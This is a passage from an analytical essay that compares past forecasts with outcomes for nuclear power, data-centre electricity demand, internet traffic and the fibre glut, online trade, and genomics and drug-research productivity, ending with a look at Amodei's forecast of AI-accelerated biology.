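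A correct total can also conceal large errors. A 1963 study by Resources for the Future got U.S. energy use in 1980 about right because demand grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and slower in the 1970s. Its medium forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. Amory Lovins, who argued for energy efficiency and renewable power, came very close to the total for 2000, but he expected the United States to be using no nuclear power by then.

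### Nuclear power: demand or cost?

Forecasts of nuclear capacity had the largest errors. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), promised electricity "too cheap to meter". The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Craig and colleagues say it designed its 1962 forecast to help sell reactors.

As orders came in, forecasters raised their estimates. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* observed in the 1960s that the top of each official range tended to become the bottom of the next. Forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, listed by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, rose from 40 gigawatts (GW) in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. (A large reactor produces slightly more than 1 GW.) Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, closest to the 1962 forecast.

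In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast that US nuclear capacity would be between 825 and 1,500 GW in 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. In 1975, the AEC's successor cut the lowest official estimate to 625 GW. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives the federal forecast for 2000 as 1,200 GW and the actual capacity as 98 GW, which means the forecast was about 12 times the actual figure.

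A rough calculation can separate the effects of lower demand and nuclear power's smaller share of supply. At 7% a year, electricity use would have grown 6.6-fold between 1972 and 2000. At the growth rates that Grid Strategies lists, it grew about 2.4-fold. If the 1,200 GW forecast was based on 7% growth, it overestimated demand by a factor of 2.8, and the remaining factor of 4.4 came from nuclear power's smaller share. On a logarithmic scale, demand then accounts for about 40% of the error. If the forecast was based on 6% growth, demand accounts for about 30%.

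Correcting either error alone would have left a large gap between forecast and actual nuclear capacity. If electricity use had followed the 7% trend but nuclear power had supplied its actual share, nuclear capacity in 2000 would have been about 275 GW. With actual electricity demand and the forecast nuclear share, it would have been about 430 GW.

Cost was probably the main reason for nuclear power's smaller share. In 1982 dollars and excluding interest, a typical reactor completed in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity, and one completed in 1978 cost $1,020. For plants under construction in 1983, the median estimate was $1,725 and the highest was $3,540. Coal plants also became more expensive, but their costs rose less and they took much less time to build. Safety regulations, waste disposal and local opposition also discouraged orders, partly by raising costs and causing delays.

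Expensive plants pushed up electricity prices, which reduced demand, and slower sales in turn left utilities with less money for construction. By September 1974, well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. American utilities ordered 246 GW of nuclear capacity in total and had cancelled about 110 GW by 1983. Even if they had completed every order, they would have had less than a third of the capacity in the AEC's lowest 1972 forecast for 2000.

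France made a similar mistake about demand but responded differently. Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, reports that official planners in 1973 expected electricity use of 400 terawatt-hours in 1985 and 750 in 2000. Actual use was 303 and 430. The state utility EDF cancelled no reactor orders, and the country was left with lasting overcapacity. So when demand falls short of a forecast, construction doesn't automatically fall short too. In the United States, investors and state regulators could refuse to keep paying.

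### Data centres

American utilities are again forecasting rapid growth in electricity demand. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds up their forecasts, expects electricity use to grow by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, up from 0.9% a year from 2021 to 2024. Utilities projected the same 5.7% rate in 1977. St. John, a reporter for the news site Canary Media, writes that utilities expect peak demand to rise by 166 GW by 2030, six times the increase they had forecast three years earlier.

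Data centres account for about 90 GW of the projected growth in peak demand, while the data centre industry estimates 60–65 GW (Energy Central, *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers*). With the lower estimates, total growth would still be around 140 GW.

Current forecasts have a different weakness from those of the 1970s. They depart from the recent trend because developers have asked utilities for power, and many of those requests will not lead to a data centre being built. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the retrospective on energy forecasts, points out in Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem* that a developer may take the same project to five or more utilities. Sierra Club's *Fools Gold* (2025) suggests that speculators with no record of building data centres may account for the largest share of proposals. The Sierra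 Club campaigns against fossil-fuel plants, so it has an interest in lower forecasts, but some utilities share its doubts. NV Energy assumes that only 15% of data centre customers without firm contracts will connect, and PacifiCorp counts no such customers.

How utilities count requests for power can greatly change their forecasts. Suppose a developer asks five utilities to supply the same 500-megawatt data centre but signs no contract. If all five count the request in full, it adds 2,500 megawatts to their combined forecasts. If they all apply NV Energy's discount, it adds 375 megawatts, and under PacifiCorp's rule it adds nothing.

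Even completed data centres often use much less power than their developers requested, according to E3's *Large loads and data centers*. Efficiency can also improve faster than forecasters expect. In 1999, according to an opinion article in Utility Dive, commentators similarly feared that computers would overwhelm the grid. American electricity use grew by only 0.8% a year in the following decade.

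London Economics International (2025), in a review for an environmental law group, concluded that other customers would probably have to pay if utilities built for customers who never arrived. RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty* reports that American regulators have proposed backtesting the forecasts against actual demand. The US Energy Information Administration has already lowered its forecast of demand growth for 2026 because it expected slower data centre development, mostly in one region (Electrical Contractor's *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu*).

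Spending gives a rough idea of how much companies are building in late 2026. Furman estimates that $840 billion a year is going into American data centres and their equipment. In 2025, a common industry estimate was that 1 GW of AI data centre cost around $50 billion, including chips. At that price, $840 billion would buy about 17 GW a year, close to the 18 GW a year needed to add 90 GW in five years. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money replaces old equipment or pays for buildings that aren't yet drawing power. Still, spending on this scale means that a large part of the forecast is based on real construction.

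The fastest growth in the forecast is still to come. Growth of 5.7% a year would raise electricity use by 32% in five years. If use grew by only 2% in the first year, it would have to grow by 6.6% in each of the next four to reach the same total.

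## The internet: traffic, online trade and the new economy

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies built for a growth rate that had already ended, much as electric utilities had in the 1970s. They believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but by then it was doubling about once a year. Forecasts of online trade and economic growth from the same period were also too high, though by smaller factors, while some sceptics badly underestimated the internet.

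### Doubling every 100 days

The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between cities. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002) reports that the claim first appeared formally in a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell.

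The US Commerce Department made the claim famous in April 1998, when Margherio, Henry and colleagues stated it twice in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, once as a fact and once as an estimate by UUNET. They cited a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power for the first, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), and the Inktomi paper for the second, as Odlyzko (2010) noted on a mailing list for network engineers. AP attributed the figure simply to the government. Sidak, in *The Failure of Good Intentions* (2003), lists Vice President Al Gore among the many officials who repeated it.

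The claim had once been nearly true. From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, traffic on American backbones grew about 92-fold, doubling every 112 days, as web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the general public online. Growth then fell back to its earlier rate. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, reported this in 1998 in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*. The table uses estimates from their *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997.

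| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Doubling every 100 days from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold in three years, so the totals differ by a factor of about 250.

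Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994, each of America's 150 million internet users would have accounted for 5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Odlyzko wrote in *Internet growth* that most users had modems that could transmit at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

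WorldCom later said that the figure referred to its network's capacity rather than to traffic, but the claim doesn't hold for capacity either. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) reproduces slides that O'Dell presented in May 2000, which show the capacity of UUNET's American network growing about sevenfold a year from 1997 to 1999, or doubling every 130 days. Capacity was also a poor guide to traffic. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, capacity grew by 165% a year from 1996 to 2001, while traffic grew by 88%.

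Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. In 2010, Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list why they had kept quiet. Some had not wanted to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders, and others had found the claim useful when they asked their own companies for money. Genuity, a backbone company, had worried that giving a lower figure would make people think it was losing customers.

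AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while AT&T's researchers published estimates that it only doubled. When Odlyzko corrected the division's managers at the end of 2000, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year and the correction meant that the company was gaining market share.

### The fibre glut

More than a dozen companies built long-distance networks of optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data as light. Odlyzko estimates that the length of American long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, engineers learned to send many more signals down each strand by using different colours of light, which raised its potential capacity about 100-fold. Together, these changes multiplied the network's potential capacity by 500, while demand grew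 only fourfold.

Demand grew so little partly because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Private lines and other business data services used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the remaining 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand after four years is:

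0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0 times the 1997 level

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, it alone would have needed 2,500 times the capacity that the whole network used in 1997, so anyone who believed the claim would have thought a 500-fold expansion much too small. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that supply could not meet demand.

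The wrong traffic forecast explains only part of the glut. Sidak also names the unexpected speed of improvement in transmission as a major cause. The builders had underestimated progress in their own industry's equipment, which let each new cable carry far more traffic than they needed. Without that progress, five times as much fibre would have been about right for four times the demand.

Investors also believed that new capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, an influential telecommunications analyst, wrote in 1998 that bandwidth was like an attic, which people fill however big it is. That May, Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, but traffic from the United States rose by less than a third. On weekdays, the link went from nearly 60% full to between 31% and 37% full.

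Even an accurate forecast might not have prevented overbuilding. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* quotes the economist Shane Greenstein as saying that many firms made large investments at once without coordination, each expecting huge demand. If ten firms each build enough for a fifth of the market, together they build twice what it needs.

In June 2001 about 95% of the fibre was idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Carriers replied that only "lit" fibre, which has equipment attached, should count as supply. TeleChoice, a consultancy working with the carriers, concluded that year that the glut was largely a myth and that traffic would use up most of the available bandwidth on major routes within three years (eWeek's *Study*). But falling prices suggested that the glut was real. Gerena reports that a fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost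 $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002.

Falling prices left many network owners unable to repay their debts. In October 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, counted more than 60 bankruptcies, nearly 500,000 lost jobs and a reported $2 trillion in lost market value across the industry (Powell (2002)). WorldCom went bankrupt that year after an accounting fraud.

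Sidak argues that rivals had good reason to believe WorldCom, because it carried about 37% of American internet traffic and companies kept their traffic data secret. Telecommunications companies had hired him to analyse the fraud, so he was not a neutral judge. Powell thought investors should have known better, and Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate had been public since 1998.

### Online trade between businesses

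Forecasters also expected companies to move much of their buying and selling onto the internet. Margherio and colleagues thought such trade might exceed $300 billion by 2002, but a year later the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in a follow-up report that online commerce had outgrown almost everyone's expectations. Forecasts then rose quickly. In November 1999, Goldman Sachs forecast $1.5 trillion for the United States in 2004 (McIntire School of Commerce, *Business To Business (B2B) Commerce*, 2020). Three months later, the research firm Forrester forecast $2.7 trillion for the same year (*eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*).

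The US Census Bureau later estimated that American manufacturers and wholesalers sold about $1.8 trillion of goods electronically in 2004, a third less than Forrester had forecast. Forrester counted only trade in which the buyer placed the final order over the internet, but the bureau also counted orders sent over private networks by electronic data interchange, which large firms had used since long before the web. If half of the $1.8 trillion went over private networks, internet orders came to $900 billion, a third of Forrester's figure.

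Goldman's forecast was too low on the broad definition. On the narrow one, it was too high if private networks carried more than a sixth of the trade, which they almost certainly did. American trade on the broad definition did not reach Forrester's $2.7 trillion until about 2006, two years later than forecast.

Forecasts for the whole world varied even more. The lowest forecast of total online commerce in 2004 listed in MediaPost's *B2B Better Than Not 2B* (2001) is $963 billion. Forrester's *North America Will Lead Global eCommerce To $6.8 Trillion In 2004* predicted about seven times as much. Gartner, another research firm, expected $7.29 trillion from trade between businesses alone, including $2.84 trillion in North America, according to InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004*. The North American figure is more than 50% above the Census Bureau's estimate for the United States, and Canada's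 economy is too small to explain the difference. No official body measured the world total in 2004.

These sums count sales rather than GDP, which makes them sound larger than they are. If a steelmaker sells steel to a carmaker, which then sells the car to a dealer, the value of the steel counts in both sales. Gartner expected total world sales of $105 trillion, more than twice the world's GDP in 2004, and its forecast was 7% of that total.

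Gartner published a forecast for each year, so readers can follow the revision. The first row comes from ClickZ's *B2B E-Commerce* and InternetNews, and the second from Pinsent Masons' *B2B e-commerce to reach $8.5 trillion in 2005*.

| World trade between businesses, $ billion | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2000 | 403 | 953 | 2,180 | 3,950 | 7,290 | |
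| Forecast made in 2001 | 433 (estimate) | 919 | 1,900 | 3,600 | 6,000 | 8,500 |

Gartner estimated that trade in 2000 was 7% above its forecast, but that year accounted for less than 4% of the growth expected by 2004. When Gartner revised the forecast, it cut the 2004 figure by 18% but extended the forecast by a year, so the headline number went up.

Forrester was further off about how firms would trade. It expected online marketplaces, where many buyers and sellers meet, to handle 53% of American online business trade by 2004. Most independent marketplaces from that period closed within a few years, and companies mainly kept buying from suppliers they already knew. Forrester had interviewed 80 executives at large firms, and more than 90% said their companies planned to trade online. They were right about that, but Forrester's own analyst said most firms weren't sure how they would take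 part in the marketplaces.

### Productivity, the budget and growth

Many people thought computers and the internet had created a "new economy" with permanently faster growth. Margherio and colleagues mentioned predictions of a 25-year "long boom", but noted that there was still little direct evidence of higher productivity outside the information technology industries.

The productivity boom was real. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by about 2.8% a year until 2004, continuing through the telecommunications crash. Growth slowed to about 1.3% a year over the following decade. The nine faster years left output per hour about 12% above the old trend but, as with electric motors in the 1920s, did not permanently raise its growth rate.

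In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed continued fast growth and projected total federal surpluses of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion, a difference of $11.7 trillion. Most of the difference came from new laws, including tax cuts, war spending and the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The projection left these out because it was based on existing laws.

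The rest, roughly $3 trillion, came mainly from a weaker economy and lower tax receipts than the CBO had expected. It had projected growth of about 3% a year, but the economy grew by about 1.6% a year from 2001 to 2011. Federal revenue fell sharply after 2000, partly because falling share prices reduced taxable capital gains. Output per hour was still growing fast at that point, so a forecaster could be right about the technology for several years and still be wrong about the budget almost immediately.

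In a January 2001 essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that the long-term growth rate would keep rising. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) compares this forecast with American growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% in only two of those years, 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be short and shallow, but the one that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. He left the growth forecast out of later versions of the essay.

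In 2024 Kurzweil argued that GDP misses most of the value of free digital services. He estimated that social media was worth more than $1 trillion a year to American users, based on how much time they spent on it. That is probably too high, because an hour on social media isn't worth an hour's wage to everyone who spends it there. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only a small part of the shortfall. American growth averaged about 2.2% a year from 2001 to 2024. At 3.5%, the economy would have been about a third larger by 2024, a difference of roughly $10 trillion a year.

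### Those who expected too little

The economist Paul Krugman made the best-known underestimate of the internet. In a 1998 magazine article, he predicted that its growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He has since said that he meant to be provocative rather than to make a careful forecast.

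He was wrong about internet use, which grew from about 100 million people worldwide at the end of 1997 to about a billion in 2005. His claim about the economy is harder to judge as of that year. Productivity had risen well above its old trend by then, but economists attribute much of the rise to computers in general, and nobody can precisely separate out the internet's share. Online shopping, advertising and video have grown so much since 2005 that his comparison with the fax machine is now clearly wrong.

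Odlyzko was right about traffic growth when most of the industry was wrong, but he misjudged how people would use the network. In 2002 he expected file transfers rather than streaming video to dominate, and wrote that internet costs at the time did not threaten Blockbuster, a video rental chain. Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, and in 2011 Netflix's streaming service accounted for about 30% of North American download traffic at peak times.

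Odlyzko and Coffman had also thought traffic might keep doubling every year for the rest of the decade. Growth slowed to roughly 50–60% a year in the later 2000s, according to his measurements.

That was still enough to put much of the fibre to use. Dreazen reports that companies were using only 2.7% of it in 2002. With traffic growing by 55% a year, they would have filled the rest in about eight years if equipment had not improved. It did improve, so each strand carried more and many stayed dark for longer. Meanwhile, cheap capacity helped new companies expand. US LEC, a North Carolina telephone company, leased lines on other companies' networks until it had enough customers to justify building its own.

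### Growth, timing and profit

Forecasts in the 1990s often combined three claims: that people would use the internet much more, that this would happen by a certain date, and that particular companies would make money from it. The first was the easiest to get right. Margherio and colleagues cited experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, which was almost exactly correct.

Dates were harder to forecast. Margherio and colleagues also expected several hundred satellites to bring fast internet connections to everywhere on the planet by 2002. Teledesic, the most ambitious project of this kind, stopped work that year, and SpaceX's Starlink began offering such a service to the public only in 2020. That was 18 years later than forecast, far too long for a company with debts to wait.

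Investors could lose money even when traffic grew quickly, because revenue also depends on price. American backbone traffic roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, while the price of the link between Los Angeles and New York fell by 89%. If all of a carrier's prices had fallen that much and its traffic had grown with the market, its revenue would have dropped by 57%. Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash* that the industry's total revenue from services nevertheless kept rising, while sales of network equipment collapsed.

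Traffic was a poor measure of value. In 2000, American mobile phone networks carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet backbones but earned about twice as much revenue, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's figures. People paid far more per bit for mobile calls than for web pages. Forecasters of AI revenue also have to predict both prices and use.

Shareholders of successful companies could also wait a long time for a return. Amazon's sales rose ninefold in 1997, and the company came to dominate online retail, but anyone who bought its shares at their peak in December 1999 lost more than 90% of the investment within two years and did not recover the loss until 2009. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites Netscape and MySpace as early leaders that lost their markets, and Google and Facebook as companies that found ways to profit from advertising. Investors could not have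 bought shares in Google or Facebook when the Commerce Department published its report in April 1998, because Google did not become a company until that September and Facebook did not start until 2004.

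## The human genome and the output of drug research

American internet traffic doubled every year in the late 1990s, which was less than investors had expected. Drug research did worse. Its tools became far cheaper, but the number of new drugs per dollar fell for sixty years. The clearest example of a cheaper tool is DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome, an organism's complete set of DNA. Reading one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 by 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses records from centres funded by the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The cost fell about 190,000-fold, halving roughly every 14 months. Computer chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 1,300-fold over the same period. The sharpest drop in sequencing costs came in 2008, with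 machines that read many fragments of DNA at once.

### What geneticists expected

The Human Genome Project, a public programme that began in 1990, set out to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 and finished in 2003. Francis Collins, who directed the American institute behind it, made most of the forecasts that included dates for what would follow.

In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) described an imaginary patient in 2010, a 23-year-old named John with high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that he has 2.5 times the average risk of heart disease and six times the average risk of lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which reduce his risk of heart disease to normal, and the lung cancer result persuades him to quit smoking.

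Politicians and company heads went further. At the announcement of the first draft in June 2000, President Clinton said that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years". Craig Venter, whose company Celera had produced a rival draft, said there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). More than 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year, but neither man gave a date by which his forecast could be tested.

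Collins did give dates for his forecasts. The table combines forecasts from *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian; a Collins lecture reported in Harvard Magazine (2001); and a review in the trade magazine GEN, which asked experts in 2021 how his predictions had turned out.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | 2014, according to the manufacturer Illumina |
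| Gene therapy works for a few conditions | 2010 | First US approval for an inherited disease in 2017 |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | On sale, but most revealed little about a person's risk |
| Scientists understand the genetic basis of most diseases | 2010 | Many single-gene diseases, but not the common ones |
| Doctors routinely test how patients will respond to many drugs | 2020 | Still rare in 2021 |
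| Treatment matched to the genetic fingerprint of every tumour | 2020 | Routine for some cancers |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness reach the market | 2020 | Very few |

The price of sequencing fell to the level Collins forecast 16 years sooner than he expected, but he was mostly too optimistic about what sequencing would do for patients. GEN nevertheless judges his predictions fairly accurate overall. Its experts included the heads of sequencing and gene therapy companies, who had reason to be generous, and it also counted forecasts for 2030 and 2040 that seemed on track. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, concluded that the health benefits Collins promised in 1999 had not arrived. The table supports their conclusion for the medical forecasts due by 2020, with cancer treatment as the main exception.

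The largest error was about the biology of common diseases. Collins and colleagues thought that five to ten genes, perhaps more, influenced diabetes. Researchers have since linked hundreds of places in the genome to type 2 diabetes, and the variants at most of them change a person's risk only slightly. If a variant raises someone's risk from 10% to 11%, a doctor can do little with that information, and a drug company has no obvious target.

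Some forecasts failed for more ordinary reasons. GEN reports that many doctors don't know how to act on the results of drug-response tests, and insurers don't always pay for the tests. The United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors to explain results to patients.

### New drugs per billion dollars

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors named the decline in drug research productivity Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" in Moore's law backwards. They counted the new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. Between 1950 and 2010 this number halved about every nine years, or 6.7 times in all, so a dollar of research spending in 2010 produced about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year while spending grew.

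They proposed four causes, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, went through with Scannell in 2026:

- **Better than the Beatles.** A new drug competes with every good old one, as if a new band had to outsell the Beatles while their records were nearly free.
- **The cautious regulator.** Each drug scandal tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again. The main American law dates from 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects.
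- **Throw money at it.** Companies responded to problems by adding staff and budget, because research had always paid well.
- **Brute-force bias.** Companies overestimated how much they would gain by testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins.

Scannell now thinks the first cause matters most. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, he notes that cheap generic copies made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. These generics push companies towards diseases such as Alzheimer's that lack good treatments and for which animal tests are poor guides. His explanation differs from the general argument that ideas get harder to find, because he thinks companies have plenty of ideas but can't tell which ones will work. He would also rename the second cause, since regulators reflect what the public wants, and people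 would now be horrified by some of the ways doctors could try out drugs on patients in the 1950s.

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell describes the trend since then as roughly flat, after a modest early rise. If the halving had continued, a billion dollars in 2026 would produce only 29% as many drugs as in 2010. Genetics contributed to this improvement by helping companies find drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, though each of these drugs treats fewer people. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a blog post about the 2012 paper, had jokingly extended the old trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's output.

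Financial measures are less encouraging. Deloitte, which follows 20 large companies, estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, though inflation probably explains part of the increase. The companies' expected return on research was 7.0% in 2025, but only 2.9% excluding GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of more than 80,000 clinical trials, found that the industry had still not achieved a lasting recovery in productivity, mainly because so many drugs fail in late trials.

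### Why faster discovery changes so little

A company first chooses a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, then designs a molecule that acts on it. It tests the molecule in cells and animals, and then in people in three phases. The pass rates below are the FDA's, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The durations are round numbers for illustration, and the last column shows them with the first two stages ten times as fast.

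| Stage | Share that move on | Years | Years with faster discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | | 2 | 0.2 |
| Design a molecule | | 2 | 0.2 |
| Test it in animals | | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 2: early signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | 33% | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 3: benefit and safety, 300–3,000 patients | 25–30% | 3 | 3 |
| FDA review | | 1 | 1 |
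| **Total** | | **12** | **8.4** |

Making discovery ten times faster would shorten the whole process by 30%. Even if discovery were instant, the remaining steps would take eight years. As in the weak-links models of the economy, the slow steps determine the total time.

The gain also happens only once. Each drug arrives 3.6 years sooner, but if companies start the same number of trials and the same share succeed, the number of new drugs per year eventually returns to what it was. Cheaper discovery does save some money. If discovery accounts for 30% of the cost of a new drug, including the cost of failures, making it ten times cheaper would yield 37% more drugs per dollar. That would reverse only about four years of the decline before 2010.

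Companies could use the savings to test more molecules, but at the FDA's rates, only about six of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. Annual American approvals only about doubled over that time. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares AI drug discovery to a Ferrari queuing at a toll booth, which represents phase 2.

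Better choices would help much more. If the phase 2 pass rate doubled, the same number of phase 1 trials would yield twice as many drugs. Scannell's explanation for why this hasn't happened is that laboratory tests have low predictive validity, meaning that their results correlate poorly with what happens in patients. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a company tests n molecules and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and true benefit both follow a bell curve, then:

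expected benefit of the chosen molecule = ρ × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the test and the benefit in patients, and m(n) is the expected top score among n molecules, measured in standard deviations. For 1,000 molecules m is 3.24, and for 100,000 it is 4.38. Testing 100 times as many molecules therefore improves the choice by 35%. A company could achieve the same improvement by raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.41. Scannell also calculated that raising the correlation by about 0.1 can help as much as a hundredfold increase in testing.

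Companies have only a weak incentive to invest in better tests, because a patent protects a molecule but not the knowledge that its target works. Once a trial has shown that the target works, competitors can design their own molecules for it without having paid for the test that found it.

### Late, or wrong?

Collins acknowledged in 2010 that the effects on medicine had so far been modest, but he told HealthDay (2010) that most of the revolution would come in the next 10 to 20 years, which would mean that the forecasts were wrong only about timing.

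Several successful drugs reached the market long after the discoveries behind them. Scientists discovered in 2003 that mutations in the gene PCSK9 cause very high cholesterol, and drugs that block its protein reached the market in 2015. The leukaemia drug imatinib, which Collins and colleagues cited as a promising example, won approval in 2001, but researchers had first seen the chromosome defect behind the disease in 1960. Given delays like these, a gene the project helped to find in 2005 would rarely have led to a drug before the late 2010s. Collins warned in 1999 that new treatments would generally need "many more years of intensive research".

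Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin offered a different explanation in *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004). They argued that biotechnology was following the usual historical pattern of slow, incremental change, and that expectations of a revolution were wildly optimistic about its speed and extent. They too expected progress to continue, so late successes such as the PCSK9 drugs are consistent with their view.

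The evidence since then favours Nightingale and Martin. Genetics has helped most with rare diseases and cancer, where one or a few mutations often have a large effect. Common diseases involve hundreds of weak genetic influences, and more time doesn't turn those into one good drug target. If the forecasts for common diseases had been wrong only about timing, they would be coming true by now, as those for gene therapy did after a seven-year delay.

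### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a roughly tenfold speedup. He imagined treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*.

Amodei allowed for the time that animal experiments, new equipment and clinical trials take, as Shimabukuro (2026) points out. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some steps have a minimum duration. His case for tenfold progress is that a small number of researchers make a large share of the major discoveries, often several each. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, and that more skill could produce more such discoveries.

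He also argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. But a drug's effectiveness doesn't change the number needed to detect rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company must give the drug to about 3,000 people.

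The COVID-19 vaccines are the best precedent for fast trials. They went from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in 11 months. Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before trial results were available, and infections were so common that large trials could produce results within months. Alzheimer's trials can't go that fast, because patients decline over years.

If progress is measured in new drugs, a tenfold increase would mean 460 approvals a year, since the FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to Charles River. At the pass rates in the table, companies would need to start about 7,200 drugs in phase 1 every year, compared with roughly 720 now. If AI raised the overall success rate from 6% to 60%, they would need to start fewer than 800. Amodei's forecast is therefore much more plausible if AI can predict which drugs will work in people than if it mainly produces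 more molecules.

The forecast has no fixed date, because the 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this could be one to two years away or considerably further off. If it arrives in 2027, the predicted progress should occur by some point between 2032 and 2037. If the AI discovered drugs instantly but trials took as long as they do now, the first of those drugs would reach patients in about 2035. For the forecast to come true in five years, trials would therefore have to be much shorter, or discoveries would have to count as progress before they become treatments.

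### AI-designed drugs in trials

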